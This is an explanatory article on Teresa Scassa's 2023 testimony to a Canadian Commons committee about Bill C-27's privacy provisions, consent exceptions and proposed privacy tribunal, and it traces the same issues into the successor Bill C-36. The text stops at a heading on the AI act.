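# Teresa Scassa's testimony on Bill C-27 before the House of Commons industry committee

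## What was Bill C-27, and how did Teresa Scassa come to testify on it?

Bill C-27, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022, was a three-part Canadian government bill that would have replaced the federal privacy law for business, set up a tribunal for privacy appeals and enacted the country's first statute on artificial intelligence (AI). Parliament never passed it. While studying the bill, the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology (INDU) invited five academics to a hearing on 26 October 2023, and Teresa Scassa was the last of them to speak.

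Scassa is a law professor at the University of Ottawa, where she holds the Canada Research Chair in Information Law and Policy. She told the committee that she was appearing in a personal capacity. Members could already have seen her work cited in a submission from the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group, a Canadian coalition. The group's *Brief on Bill C-27* (2023), sent to the committee a month before the hearing, cites her 2020 work on a human rights-based approach to data protection.

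### Three acts in one bill

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) has been Canada's federal privacy law for the private sector for more than twenty years. The Privacy Commissioner, an independent officer, investigates complaints under it but can issue only non-binding findings, and the act has no administrative fines. Canada also faced pressure from abroad. About two decades ago, the European Commission judged Canadian protection "adequate", which let personal data flow from Europe to Canadian businesses without further safeguards. The Centre for Digital Rights' *Not Fit For Purpose* (2023) warned that European court rulings and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation of 2018 had since made the standard stricter.

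Part 1 of Bill C-27, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act (CPPA), would have replaced PIPEDA's privacy rules. It kept consent as the usual basis for handling personal data and added exceptions. The Commissioner would have gained the power to issue orders and recommend fines.

Part 2 would have created the Personal Information and Data Protection Tribunal. Companies and complainants could have appealed the Commissioner's decisions to the Tribunal, which would also have decided whether to impose the fines he recommended.

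Part 3, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), had no counterpart in the government's earlier privacy bill. Its main duties would have concerned "high-impact" AI systems, a term the original text left to later regulations to define.

According to the transcript on openparliament.ca, Mark Schaan, a senior official in the industry department, told the committee that these were "three stand-alone pieces of legislation" that would each become a statute. Brian Masse of the New Democratic Party (NDP) said his party had asked the Speaker for a ruling on the combination, and that the House would vote separately on the AI part. The committee still had to study all three together.

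### The bill's course, and its successor

Bill C-27 was the government's second attempt. It had introduced Bill C-11, the Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2020, in November 2020, but that bill died on 15 August 2021, when Parliament dissolved for an election. François-Philippe Champagne, then the innovation minister, tabled Bill C-27 on 16 June 2022. The bill took ten months to pass second reading, the debate on a bill's principle, and the House referred it to INDU on 24 April 2023. Hearings opened on 26 September 2023 with testimony from Champagne.

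After hearing from witnesses, the committee began clause-by-clause review, in which members debate and vote on each provision and any amendments to it. Barry Sookman, a lawyer who also testified, gave the starting date as 8 April 2024. A week later, members were still on the privacy part and had removed a phrase about "accepted practices", according to The Wire Report's *INDU committee takes out “accepted practices” language from C-27* (2024). The committee never reported the bill back to the House. On 6 January 2025 the government had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and caused bills that had not passed to lapse. The law firm Gowling WLG (2026) dates the end of both the bill and the committee's study to that day.

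The government tried again seventeen months later, when Evan Solomon, its minister for AI and digital innovation, tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill would enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act, which Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) describes as the third attempt in six years. It takes up the privacy part of Bill C-27, and its long title mentions neither a tribunal act nor an AI act. According to Gowling WLG, the bill would recognize privacy as a fundamental right and establish a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission of Canada.

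Bill C-36 does not appear to have got far. In late August 2026, Parliament of Canada's *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed the bill's status as "At second reading", but the second-reading debate had not begun. The bill had only completed first reading, on the day it was introduced. The House was due back on 21 September. On 19 September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected the fall session to decide the bill's fate. No later step is confirmed as of early December 2026.

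### Meeting 92

The official transcript of the hearing is number 92 of the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence* (2023). Joël Lightbound, a Liberal, chaired the meeting. Members from the governing Liberals, the Conservatives, the Bloc Québécois and the NDP asked questions. A vote in the House delayed the start to 3:45 p.m., and the meeting ran for about two hours.

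Each witness had five minutes. Colin Bennett, a political scientist at the University of Victoria, spoke first, from Australia. Michael Geist, who holds a research chair in internet law at the University of Ottawa, followed him. Vivek Krishnamurthy of the University of Colorado Law School then focused on children's privacy, and Brenda McPhail of McMaster University presented a brief she had written with two colleagues. Scassa spoke last.

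Scassa focused on the CPPA, but told members that she also had "very substantial concerns" about AIDA and would take questions on it. Her three main points concerned implied consent, the sharing of data for "socially beneficial purposes" (proposed section 39) and publicly available personal information (proposed section 51). She closed by saying that federal political parties should have to follow the same rules as everyone else.

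After her five-minute statement, Scassa spoke four times. Masse asked the online witnesses a question about the tribunal, and she answered. The Conservative Rick Perkins asked her and McPhail how to shift the bill's balance back towards the individual, and the chair prompted her to speak twice more near the end. Most of the questions that afternoon went to Geist. Her oral evidence is therefore brief, and it covers some parts of the bill much more fully than others.

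Masse arrived late, and the Conservative Brad Vis missed the opening statements because he was debating a different bill in the House. Perkins left for a while to take an urgent call, and the Liberal Ryan Turnbull, who had also been speaking in the House, missed part of the hearing. Such absences were not unusual for a committee on a sitting day, but they help explain why some of the questions repeated points the witnesses had already covered.

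### Amendments without a text

A larger difficulty was that nobody at the hearings had the text of the bill the government now wanted. At the first hearing, on 26 September, Champagne announced a wide range of amendments in a twelve-minute opening statement. Under questioning, he and his officials revealed that the department had not yet drafted them and planned to release the wording only at clause-by-clause review, after the last witness had testified. Geist (2023) wrote the next day that the minister had broken the hearings before they had properly begun.

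On 17 October, members took up a motion to make the government produce its drafts. The amended version that Lightbound read out, reproduced on openparliament.ca, ordered the industry and justice departments to deposit draft texts by 20 October, but only for Part 1 of the bill, the CPPA. Some wording arrived before meeting 92, but Perkins compared getting it to pulling teeth and thought parts of it "wholly inadequate". For AIDA, the witnesses had what Geist described as essentially a memo from the minister, which listed the kinds of system the minister intended to treat as high-impact.

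When the Conservative Ryan Williams asked on 26 October whether the minister had broken the bill, Geist repeated his charge in a slightly different form. He said that announcing many changes and then withholding the text "broke the hearings", because witnesses were commenting on an old bill and everybody's time was "being wasted a bit". He also objected to the omnibus format. Witnesses had five minutes to cover two or three distinct laws, so they had to choose between privacy and AI, and he called the appearance one of the hardest he had made in a very long time. He proposed shelving the AI part for the moment or splitting the work into two studies, perhaps with a second committee.

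Turnbull, for the Liberals, responded by asking Geist to acknowledge what had improved. Geist readily named the stronger enforcement powers and penalties and agreed that something was better than nothing. Turnbull also said that AIDA had gone through more than 300 consultations. That may be a fair reply to the charge that the government had not consulted, but it does not address the missing text.

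Scassa regretted that the committee had to split its time between the privacy law and AIDA, but she did not complain about the late amendments. The gap in the draft amendments mattered less to her statement than it would have to one on AI, because she kept to Part 1, where some wording existed. She did not discuss that wording, and her criticisms apply to the bill as tabled in June 2022.

### What she put on the record in writing

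Scassa told members that they could find many of her concerns in her own writings and in the report that the Centre for Digital Rights had submitted. She did not list titles. A University of Ottawa notice shows that she also posted her opening comments separately.

She then said she was "generally supportive" of the amendments that Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne had recommended in his 26 April 2023 letter to the chair. The letter accompanies a submission from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2023) with 15 recommendations, five of which treat privacy as a right. Dufresne wanted the law to call privacy a fundamental right, protect the best interests of children, hold companies to specific and explicit purposes, extend fines to inappropriate uses of data, and let people have their data deleted even if a company's retention schedule is still running.

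The next five concern innovation and the public interest:

- privacy built into the design of products, with impact assessments for high-risk projects
- a stronger framework for de-identified and anonymized information
- explanations, on request, of automated decisions and profiling
- limits on the government's power to create exceptions by regulation
- a research exception that covers only scholarly research

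The remaining five are about making the system work. They would let individuals use authorized representatives, speed up review of the Commissioner's decisions, and give him more flexible compliance agreements, better timelines and more room to collaborate with other Canadian regulators.

Dufresne regarded Bill C-27 as "a step in the right direction" and an improvement on both PIPEDA and Bill C-11, but thought it needed amending. Scassa introduced her main points as "three other points", so they are best read as additions to his list. She generally supported the 15 items on that list but did not go through them one by one, so her support may not have extended to every detail.

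The Centre for Digital Rights, a non-profit that The Logic (2022) connects with the technology executive Jim Balsillie, took a much harder line. Its report, dated 2 October 2023, contains more than 40 recommendations. The Centre wanted Parliament to scrap the tribunal and start over on AIDA, neither of which Dufresne asked for in his 15 points.

The Centre wrote that report and, according to a footnote in the summary, "consulted mainly" with three professors: Scassa, Bennett and Andrew Clement. The summary does not attribute any recommendation to any one of the three. Scassa referred members to the report for many of her concerns, so it is good evidence of views she endorsed in general, but it does not reliably show her position on any particular clause.

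The Centre's call to eliminate implied consent matches what Scassa told the committee. But its list of recommendations omits sections 39 and 51, which took up most of her statement, and includes proposals she didn't raise at the hearing, such as renaming the act and making directors personally liable.

In her statement, Scassa offered to supply sample language for section 51. Lightbound accepted as soon as she finished, saying he thought he spoke for the whole committee. Near the end of the meeting, the chair returned to section 39 and invited her, and then all the witnesses, to send proposed amendments through the clerk. A search found no brief or follow-up under Scassa's own name.

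## Which uses of personal data without consent did she want restricted?

Scassa's three main points all concerned ways a company could handle personal data without clearly asking the person first. There is no sign that members voted on any of these points, or on her request about political parties, during clause-by-clause review. The text of Bill C-36 is therefore the best guide to what became of her requests.

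### Implied consent and legitimate interest

A company relies on implied consent when it infers agreement from what people do. PIPEDA allowed this, and the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-27* (2022) kept it in subsection 15(5) of the CPPA. The subsection required express consent unless implied consent was appropriate, given the person's reasonable expectations and the sensitivity of the information.

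Subsection 18(3), the legitimate interest exception, was new. It let a company collect or use data without the person's knowledge or consent, on these conditions:

- The company's legitimate interest outweighs any potential adverse effect on the person.
- A reasonable person would expect the collection or use for such an activity.
- The purpose is not to influence the person's behaviour or decisions.
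- The company first identifies likely adverse effects, takes reasonable steps to reduce them and meets any further requirements in regulations.
- It records its assessment and gives the Commissioner a copy on request.

Scassa argued that this exception now served the same purpose as implied consent. She said that keeping both would let companies avoid the conditions and would confuse those honestly trying to choose the right one. She proposed to "get rid of implied consent", which European law does not accept as a basis for processing data. Bennett had already told members that companies could "have it both ways".

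A grocery chain might want to analyse customers' loyalty card purchases to plan its stock. Under 18(3), it would have to weigh the effects on customers, write down its assessment and describe the activity in its public privacy information. Under implied consent, it would explain the use in plain language and treat continued use of the card as agreement. It would have to consider what customers expect and how sensitive the data is, but it would not need a written assessment. If the chain wanted to use the same records to send each customer offers designed to make them spend more, it could not rely on 18(3), which bars uses meant to influence people's decisions, but the implied consent rule contains no such ban.

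The bill addressed this in subsection 15(6), which Scassa did not mention. Under that subsection, it "is not appropriate" to rely on implied consent for an activity described in 18(3). So for the stock planning, the chain seems to have to use the exception and meet its conditions. The offers are harder to classify. On one reading, they are still an activity in which the chain has a legitimate interest, so 15(6) applies and the chain needs express consent. On another, an activity that fails the conditions is not one "described in" 18(3), so the chain could again rely on implied consent. The second reading would be perverse, because an activity would escape the conditions by failing them, but the wording allows it.

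Subsection 15(6) also had a plainer gap, because it covered only collection and use. Subsection 18(3) did not permit a chain to disclose its records to another company, but the chain could still claim implied consent for doing so. Scassa's claim was therefore too broad as she put it, but she was right that companies could avoid the conditions.

Geist was concerned about enforcement. He found "not appropriate" an odd phrase for a statute and pointed out that it carried no penalty. The bill's list of fineable provisions supports his point, since it includes only two parts of section 15, the general duty to obtain valid consent in 15(1) and the ban on demanding unnecessary consent as a condition of service in 15(7). The Commissioner could have ordered a company that wrongly relied on implied consent to stop. He could perhaps also have argued that wrongly implied consent is not valid consent,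 which would have brought the case under 15(1), with a fine of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was higher. But a company facing a fine that large would have had good reason to contest the argument.

Scassa's remedy also has a drawback. People may never learn about a use of their data under subsection 18(3), whereas a company that relies on implied consent must at least inform them of the use and let them withdraw consent.

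McPhail wanted to strike out 18(3) itself. She called it "dangerously permissive" because the company decides whether its own interest outweighs the harm, and she warned that firms might use it to justify facial recognition. Iqwinder Gaheer, a Liberal member, replied that without such an exception there would be no Google Street View. McPhail then said that if the exception stayed, companies should at least have to justify their interest to the public.

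Two days earlier, Éloïse Gratton, a privacy lawyer at Borden Ladner Gervais, had made the opposite complaint to the committee. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 091* (2023), she welcomed the exception but thought it too narrow for innovative businesses. The brief by Gratton, Nagy and Du Perron, in *C-27*, gives the reasons. The Canadian test weighed a company's interest against "any potential adverse effect", while the European one asks whether the person's interests or fundamental rights override it. The Canadian exception also excluded disclosure, even to a business partner helping to improve a service.

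Bill C-36 is closer to Gratton's position than to Scassa's or McPhail's. It keeps the wording on implied consent and extends the legitimate interest exception in 18(3) to disclosure. A company now has to weigh its interest against only "reasonably foreseeable" adverse effects, but it must describe that interest in writing and carry out a privacy impact assessment.

The new bill closes the disclosure gap in subsection 15(6), though breaching that subsection still carries no penalty of its own. It also adds fines for breaching subsection 12(1), which requires a company's purposes to be ones a reasonable person would consider appropriate, whether or not it has consent. Geist and former Privacy Commissioner Daniel Therrien had both asked for these fines, which would give the regulator another way to pursue a company that misused implied consent.

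### Data shared for "socially beneficial purposes"

Section 39 would have let a company disclose de-identified data without the person's knowledge or consent. The recipient could be a government institution, a health care institution, a university or college, a public library, or an organization with a mandate, under a law or government contract, to carry out a socially beneficial purpose. Such purposes included health, public amenities and infrastructure, and the environment. The government could add other recipients and purposes by regulation.

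Scassa's objection depended on the meaning of "de-identified". Under Bill C-27, the word described data altered so that nobody could *directly* identify a person from it, though some risk of identification remained. "Anonymized" data had to be altered irreversibly, so that nobody could identify a person directly or indirectly, by any means. To illustrate the difference, McPhail told the committee that a record without a name may still contain a postal code, a gender and a few other facts that together may identify one person.

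Gratton and colleagues note that Bill C-11, the 2020 version, had no separate definition of "anonymize". According to Scassa, its definition of "de-identified" meant what people now understand by "anonymized", and McPhail likewise recalled that it had covered indirect identifiers. Bill C-27 defined the two terms separately and gave "de-identified" the weaker meaning. It kept section 39 verbatim, so that section now permitted the release of riskier data.

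Scassa thought sharing data for the public good was "a useful idea", but questioned whether the public would accept it on these terms. She gave the example of the Public Health Agency of Canada, which had used data on Canadians' movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. The House of Commons ethics committee held hearings on this. *Bill C-27*, a Library of Parliament summary (Charland, Savoie and van den Berg, 2022), lists the committee's 2022 report among the calls for privacy reform.

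Scassa told members that such sharing may be justifiable, and she did not call the agency's purpose improper. But she said people lose trust when they suddenly discover that a public body has their information. Section 39 risked the same loss of trust, because people would not know about the sharing and could not opt out, and the Commissioner would have no chance to review it.

She asked that companies give the Commissioner written notice of any sharing, and ideally notify the public too. She also wanted them to sign a data-sharing agreement with the recipient and send the Commissioner a copy. Other sections of the bill already had similar requirements. Section 35 required a company to inform the Commissioner before disclosing data for research, and section 22 required a contract limiting the use of data shared during a business sale. An agreement was even more important under section 39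 because the CPPA would not bind recipients that were federal institutions covered by the Privacy Act, the separate law for government.

Lightbound, the chair, noticed the contrast with section 35 and asked near the end of the meeting whether section 39 needed the same oversight. Geist agreed that the section was open to very broad interpretation and deferred to Scassa, who "completely" agreed that it had problems. Lightbound inferred from her answers that the section might require anonymized data. That requirement would have made the section almost pointless, because the CPPA did not apply to anonymized data and a company could already share it with anyone. Her proposals on notice and contracts were more workable.

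When the chair asked about research disclosures under section 35, Geist said that the Commissioner's office was short of resources and that its findings sometimes took 12 to 18 months. Krishnamurthy doubted that notifying the Commissioner would achieve much unless someone also analysed the risks. The same problems would arise with the notices Scassa wanted.

Scassa's position on safeguards was not far from that of the witnesses who wanted more data sharing. Witnesses at the previous meeting had considered section 39 from the perspective of organizations that hold data. Gratton wanted private companies to be able to receive data under that section too, because they might have the talent and resources to put it to good use. In her brief, she accepted that this would require a privacy impact assessment and contracts limiting the use of the data. The Canadian Anonymization Network, whose members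 are large holders of data, also proposed extra protections for these disclosures.

The Network mainly complained that the definition of "anonymize" set a practically unworkable standard. It wanted the test to be whether there was a reasonably foreseeable risk of identification in the circumstances. Members seem to have reached this definition during clause-by-clause review, since the "accepted practices" language they removed in April 2024 matches the definition's reference to "generally accepted best practices".

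Bill C-36 omits that phrase and adopts the Network's test of reasonably foreseeable risk. It also drops the exception for socially beneficial purposes and the research exception in section 35, and confirms that de-identified data remains personal information. Scassa had wanted to repair section 39, so removing it goes further than she asked. But a company may still be able to give data to a health agency without consent in two ways. It can anonymize the data to the new, less absolute standard, or try to rely on the legitimate interest exception, which now covers disclosure. Neither requires it to notify the Commissioner in advance.

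### Publicly available information

Section 51 allowed a company to collect, use or disclose personal information without consent if the information was publicly available and the regulations specified it. A company therefore could not use a photograph without consent under this section just because anyone could see it online. The wording came from PIPEDA, and the Privacy Commissioner's position was that the exception did not cover personal information on social media.

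Scassa illustrated the risk with Clearview AI, an American company that scraped photographs of people from publicly accessible websites. It made a biometric face print from each photograph, a digital description of the face that software can match against other pictures, and stored the prints in a huge facial recognition database. She told the chair that a picture of someone receiving an award can go very quickly from "an innocent photograph to sensitive biometric data". Krishnamurthy said the privacy commissioners who studied the company found that it violated essentially all existing Canadian privacy laws, though its location raised questions about how far those laws applied.

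The bill reproduced the existing rule, and Scassa worried that even if this rule excluded what Clearview did, it could easily change. The proposed tribunal might reject the Commissioner's interpretation, and the government could widen the exception by regulation, without a vote in Parliament. Section 52 barred companies from using the exception to harvest email addresses with specialised software or to collect data by unlawfully accessing a computer system, but it did not cover photographs on an open web page.

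She offered two drafting options for the exception. The first, which Therrien had proposed while he was Commissioner, would limit it to cases where the person "would have no reasonable expectation of privacy" in the information. The second would move the list of permitted sources from the regulations into the act and update it.

The first option could adapt to new technology, but the Commissioner, the tribunal and the courts would have to decide what people can reasonably expect, so the risk of a changed interpretation would remain. A list in the act would be harder to alter but would go out of date sooner. Scassa did not choose between them, though her closing demand that the law forbid harvesting data from the internet "except in limited circumstances set out in the statute" fits the list better.

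When Perkins later asked Geist about the danger, Geist said Scassa was "exactly right". He said that much of the data online had never had proper consent, and that even where people had agreed to one use, a new use might be wholly different. Gratton and colleagues read the restriction in much the same way. They accepted that it guarded against unethical uses, but regretted that it also kept legitimate organizations from using the large volume of data on the web to develop new products.

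The chair asked whether any jurisdiction treats public facts about a person as sensitive once enough of them are collected. Scassa gave Clearview as an example of the problem but did not name a jurisdiction. Krishnamurthy pointed to article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which protects data when processing it reveals something sensitive. He said his own grocery shopping could become health information if it showed that he bought a lot of potato chips and little fresh fruit.

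Bill C-36 adopts neither of Scassa's options. Its section 50 repeats the old section 51 word for word and again leaves the list to regulations. The new bill does address the chair's concern, however. Its definition of personal information includes facts that a company infers about someone, and it describes as sensitive both health information and biometric data that can uniquely identify a person. A face print would clearly count as sensitive, and a conclusion about a shopper's health probably would too.

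### Political parties

In her only two sentences on political parties, Scassa called it "unacceptable" that the CPPA's obligations did not apply to them. The bill mainly covered organizations' commercial activities. Most of what a party does with voter data is not commercial, so the bill largely excluded parties without exempting them by name.

Bennett and Geist argued more fully for applying privacy law to political parties. Bennett said the government was relying on privacy provisions in federal election law that were much weaker than those in Bill C-27. Geist thought the real reason for leaving parties out was that they had "grown addicted" to the data and feared that voters would refuse consent if asked. Two days earlier, Therrien had told the committee that applying privacy law to parties was one of the recommendations the government had not accepted.

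Late in the meeting, Turnbull answered for the governing Liberals that the government was studying a recommendation from the Chief Electoral Officer on stronger privacy measures and would have more to say "in due course". He did not commit the government to bringing political parties under the CPPA.

Bill C-36 does not add them either. It has a schedule of organizations to which the act would not otherwise apply, but the only entry is the World Anti-Doping Agency. The cabinet could add others by order, without a new bill.

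### The trouble with starting again

Perkins asked whether removing the legitimate interest exception would be enough to shift the balance back towards the individual, or whether the purpose clause and the research exception also had to change. McPhail answered that the bill had a series of interlocking flaws.

Scassa replied that the government had created a problem by rewriting the whole law instead of making targeted amendments. The bill copied many provisions verbatim from PIPEDA but changed the concepts around them. Section 39 had gone wrong in this way between Bill C-11 and Bill C-27, and she feared there were other cases that nobody had noticed. She said that experts asked for their top three concerns gave 15, 20 or 25 and considered those short lists.

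If the bill passed, she expected people to keep finding such problems over the next few years, with little prospect of fixing them quickly. Geist had said that PIPEDA required a review every five years, but that it took years for anyone to act on the first one and he could recall no effective review since. Bill C-36, which again replaces PIPEDA's privacy rules outright, also provides for a review every five years.

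## Why did she doubt the proposed privacy tribunal?

Scassa thought Parliament could fix the enforcement of privacy law without creating a new body. Her opening statement mentioned the tribunal only in passing, saying it might overturn the Commissioner's narrow reading of the rule on publicly available information. When Masse later asked whether any online witnesses had a view, she said she was "less enamoured" of the idea than Geist, who had just defended it.

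### How a complaint moves under PIPEDA

Anyone who thinks a company has misused their data can complain to the Privacy Commissioner online for free. His office settles about 70% of complaints early, through mediation and similar methods, according to Runa Angus, an industry department official (House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology, *Evidence, Number 126*, 2024).

If that fails, the Commissioner investigates and issues a report of findings. He may recommend changes, but the company can ignore them. He or the complainant can then ask the Federal Court for an order, and the complainant can also seek damages. The company cannot use this process to challenge the report.

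The judge hears the case *de novo*, or from the beginning. The Commissioner has to prove the facts again like any other plaintiff, and the court owes his conclusions no deference. Angus said cases take two years on average to reach the Federal Court, and appeals can follow. For instance, the Commissioner made findings against Facebook over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, but in 2023 the Federal Court ruled that he had not proved his case. His appeal was still pending in May 2024.

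### How it would have moved under Bill C-27

The new process kept the free complaint and the early settlement, then changed almost everything after that:

1. The Commissioner investigated and, if necessary, held an inquiry at which he heard both sides. He could also sign a compliance agreement with the company at this stage.
2. He made a finding. If the company had broken the law, he could order it to do something or to stop.
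3. He could recommend a fine, but only the tribunal could impose one.
4. The company or the complainant could appeal his findings, orders and decisions to the tribunal, which could substitute its own.
5. The tribunal's ruling was final. The Federal Court could review whether the tribunal had acted reasonably and lawfully, but could not retry the case.

Under section 103, the tribunal would have deferred to the Commissioner on the facts, and on how the law applied to them, unless he had made a "palpable and overriding error". It would have decided pure questions of law without deferring to him.

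The cabinet would have appointed the tribunal's three to six members, at least three of them with experience in information and privacy law.

### Masse's worry and Geist's answer

Masse had the Competition Tribunal in mind. The Competition Bureau investigates mergers and the Tribunal rules on them. The Tribunal had recently ruled against the Bureau over the merger of two telecoms companies, Rogers and Shaw. Masse feared that the Privacy Commissioner "could be in the same boat". He said department officials had told him this couldn't happen, but others were now telling him it could.

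Geist found the scepticism understandable but thought a tribunal might still help. The Federal Court considers each case afresh, so a company facing a difficult case has good reason to keep fighting for a second chance. Courts give more weight to the rulings of an expert tribunal, so the decisions of a properly constituted one could be harder to overturn. He noted that Bill C-11 had required only one privacy expert, while Bill C-27 required half the members to be experts. In his opening statement he had also argued that how soon a complainant gets a binding final outcome matters, rather than how quickly the Commissioner finishes his part.

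Masse tried to sum this up as a tribunal that industry would respect. Geist corrected him, saying he cared whether the courts respected it, not whether business did.

### Her three arguments

Scassa began by telling the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the *de novo* hearing came from PIPEDA itself, so Parliament could keep the Federal Court and require "that it not be a proceeding de novo". Geist had traced the practice to the courts, which do not regard the Commissioner as an independent tribunal. On either account, Parliament could tell the court how much to defer to the Commissioner. Geist wanted the tribunal mainly to secure that deference, so this option would meet most of his case for it. It would not provide specialist judges, the other advantage he saw in a tribunal.

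She pointed out that companies could appeal the Commissioner's findings as well as his orders. She described a finding as the Commissioner "expressing particular views about the law", and thought it odd to let an appointed tribunal overrule an independent regulator's opinions.

She was right about the text, but a finding under Bill C-27 would have been more than an opinion. Section 107 would have let people sue a company for damages once the Commissioner found a violation and the company either lost its appeal or let the deadline to appeal pass. A company that might face a class action because of a finding has a fair claim to contest it first, which Scassa did not mention.

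Her last argument concerned Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec, which have their own privacy laws for business. Their commissioners often investigate jointly with the federal one and try to agree on what the laws mean. The provincial commissioners can issue orders, subject only to judicial review. If the federal Commissioner joined them in a finding, the company could appeal his part of it to the tribunal, which "might rule otherwise".

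In a joint investigation that ended in 2022, the four commissioners found that the coffee chain Tim Hortons had illegally tracked customers' locations. If Bill C-27 had been in force and the chain had appealed, the tribunal might have read the federal consent rule more leniently. The same tracking could then have been lawful in Ontario, where the federal act applies, and unlawful in Vancouver, Calgary and Montreal. The commissioners would also have had less reason to negotiate a common interpretation next time, knowing that the tribunal might overturn the federal one.

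This is the strongest of her three points, because agreement among commissioners is largely agreement about the law, and the tribunal would have owed the federal Commissioner no deference on questions of law. But a Federal Court judge can already disagree with a joint finding, and could still have done so under the reformed court process she described.

None of this fully answers the objection that David Fraser, a privacy lawyer at McInnes Cooper, had raised with the committee two days earlier. Fraser thought it wrong for one office to be privacy advocate, educator, police, judge and "executioner". He wanted an arm's-length body to decide both whether a company had broken the law and what it should pay, with the Commissioner acting as prosecutor.

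Fraser would have accepted either the Federal Court or the new tribunal in that role, so his argument does not require a tribunal. But it is in tension with Scassa's first point, because the more a court has to defer to the Commissioner, the more the Commissioner becomes the judge that Fraser did not want him to be. Bill C-27 only partly matched Fraser's position, since the Commissioner would still have decided who had broken the law and issued the orders.

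Scassa ended by saying she had "quite a number of concerns" about the structure. Unlike the Centre for Digital Rights, she didn't ask members to delete it.

### The fight over the tribunal in 2024

The committee returned to the tribunal seven months later, during clause-by-clause review. On 22 May 2024 the Conservative Ryan Williams moved an amendment, CPC-9, to remove the tribunal from the CPPA and let the Commissioner impose fines himself. He called the tribunal needless bureaucracy that would delay justice and hamper joint investigations, citing Tim Hortons among his examples.

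Angus and her colleague Samir Chhabra defended the tribunal over three meetings. In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 124* (2024), Chhabra argued that the same person should not investigate, judge and punish, particularly when the fines could be so large. A week later he warned that a court might well overturn the Commissioner's decisions on constitutional grounds if there were no separate body, leaving Canada with a "toothless regulator".

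Both officials also insisted the tribunal would be faster. They contrasted the two-year wait for the Federal Court with the wait for the Social Security Tribunal, which Angus said had heard cases in 43 days in 2021–22. The comparison is poor because benefits disputes are rarely as complicated as cases against multinational technology companies. Chhabra admitted he could not estimate the new tribunal's workload.

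The bigger weakness in their argument was that they kept comparing a tribunal that would defer to the Commissioner with a court that would start afresh. Scassa had already told the committee that the court did not have to start afresh. Angus explained that the court did so because the Commissioner had no power to make decisions, which Bill C-27 would have given him.

Jean-Denis Garon of the Bloc Québécois made the same point without mentioning Scassa. He asked why members could not give the Federal Court the standard of review that the bill set for the tribunal. Angus replied that they would probably have to amend the Federal Courts Act and separate the Commissioner's investigators from his adjudicators. Garon said that the bill already enacted three statutes, and that it was hard to pity a government that had to amend a fourth.

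He was equally unimpressed by the officials' claims about expertise. They said the Federal Court lacked it, yet cited the Commissioner's defeats in that court as a reason to have a tribunal. Chhabra first told members that about 50 cases had gone to court since 2003 and that judges had disagreed with the Commissioner in 70% of them, which implies about 35 defeats. On 29 May he put the total at about 46 and applied the 70% only to the minority in which the Commissioner was a primary appellant, which implies about 15 defeats at most.

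The officials had a better answer on the Competition Tribunal. Chhabra said that the Competition Bureau cannot issue orders, and that the Competition Tribunal is the first body to decide its cases and owes it no deference. The Privacy Commissioner would have had the power to issue orders himself, and the privacy tribunal would have accepted most of his factual findings. These differences make Rogers–Shaw a weak guide to what would have happened, though the worry about political appointments, which Masse also raised, remains.

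Each side also overstated its support among witnesses. Williams counted Fraser as an opponent, although Fraser's opening statement had accepted the tribunal as one of two suitable bodies. He also listed "the University of Ottawa", although its two law professors at meeting 92 had disagreed with each other. Angus listed Geist as a supporter without mentioning most of Geist's conditions. Both sides claimed the support of Elizabeth Denham, a former British information commissioner.

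Angus and Perkins also disagreed about Commissioner Dufresne's position on the tribunal. Angus said Dufresne had not asked for its removal, and none of his 15 written recommendations asked for that. But Perkins read out testimony from October 2023 in which Dufresne had called the tribunal a "fourth layer of review". Dufresne had suggested either sending its decisions straight to the Federal Court of Appeal or having no tribunal and letting his office impose fines, subject to review by the Federal Court.

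The committee discussed Scassa's argument about the provinces more fully than her others, mostly through another witness. Diane McLeod, Alberta's privacy commissioner, had told the committee that appeals to the tribunal might affect joint investigations. When the Conservative Brad Vis pressed the officials on this, Chhabra answered that the tribunal would have "no impact whatsoever" on the Commissioner's ability to take part in them. He cited subsection 119(2), which let the Commissioner make agreements with his provincial counterparts. The commissioners could therefore still have investigated together, but Scassa was concerned about what would happen to their shared conclusions afterwards.

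Vis then referred to Scassa's remarks about the independence of the appointed tribunal and asked how many members it would have and who would choose them. He did not address her three arguments.

In the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence, Number 125* (2024), Masse told officials on 27 May that he was "not entirely enamoured by this tribunal", almost the words Scassa had used to him. Two days later he announced that he would support removing the tribunal. He said it had some benefits, but nobody had made a good enough case for it, and any spare money should go to the Commissioner. He wanted the Commissioner to act first and the courts to follow, which is close to what Scassa had described, though he did not credit her.

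His support mattered because the opposition parties had just outvoted the Liberals six to five on another motion. But CPC-9 also deleted people's right to sue for damages, which Perkins called an error. His first attempt to restore that right would have let people go to court without waiting for the Commissioner, and the officials warned of many lawsuits and conflicting interpretations. Masse planned a further change so that people would still have to go to the Commissioner first.

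The committee turned to a competition bill on 3 June, according to House of Commons minutes. It is unclear whether members ever voted on CPC-9.

### The commission in Bill C-36

The government has since proposed a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission in Bill C-36 instead of a tribunal. The commission would deal with online safety as well as privacy.

That removes the immediate target of Scassa's second and third objections, since companies would have no separate privacy tribunal where they could contest a finding or undo a joint interpretation. They could still go to court. If judges decided questions of law without deferring to the commission, a ruling could still leave the federal regulator and its provincial partners with different interpretations.

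The government has only partly addressed Scassa's first objection. She had suggested changing how the Federal Court hears privacy cases, but the government has again chosen to create a new institution.

Fraser's objection matters more if the commission both investigates companies and fines them. Quebec's privacy regulator, the Commission d'accès à l'information, offers one solution. It can impose fines, but it has separate divisions for oversight and adjudication, and administrative judges within the organization hear appeals. In 2024 the officials thought it would be very difficult to build such a separation into the Privacy Commissioner's office, partly because he also enforces the Privacy Act against the government. It should be easier in a body designed with that separation from the start, provided that different people investigate and decide.

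## What did she tell the committee about the AI act?

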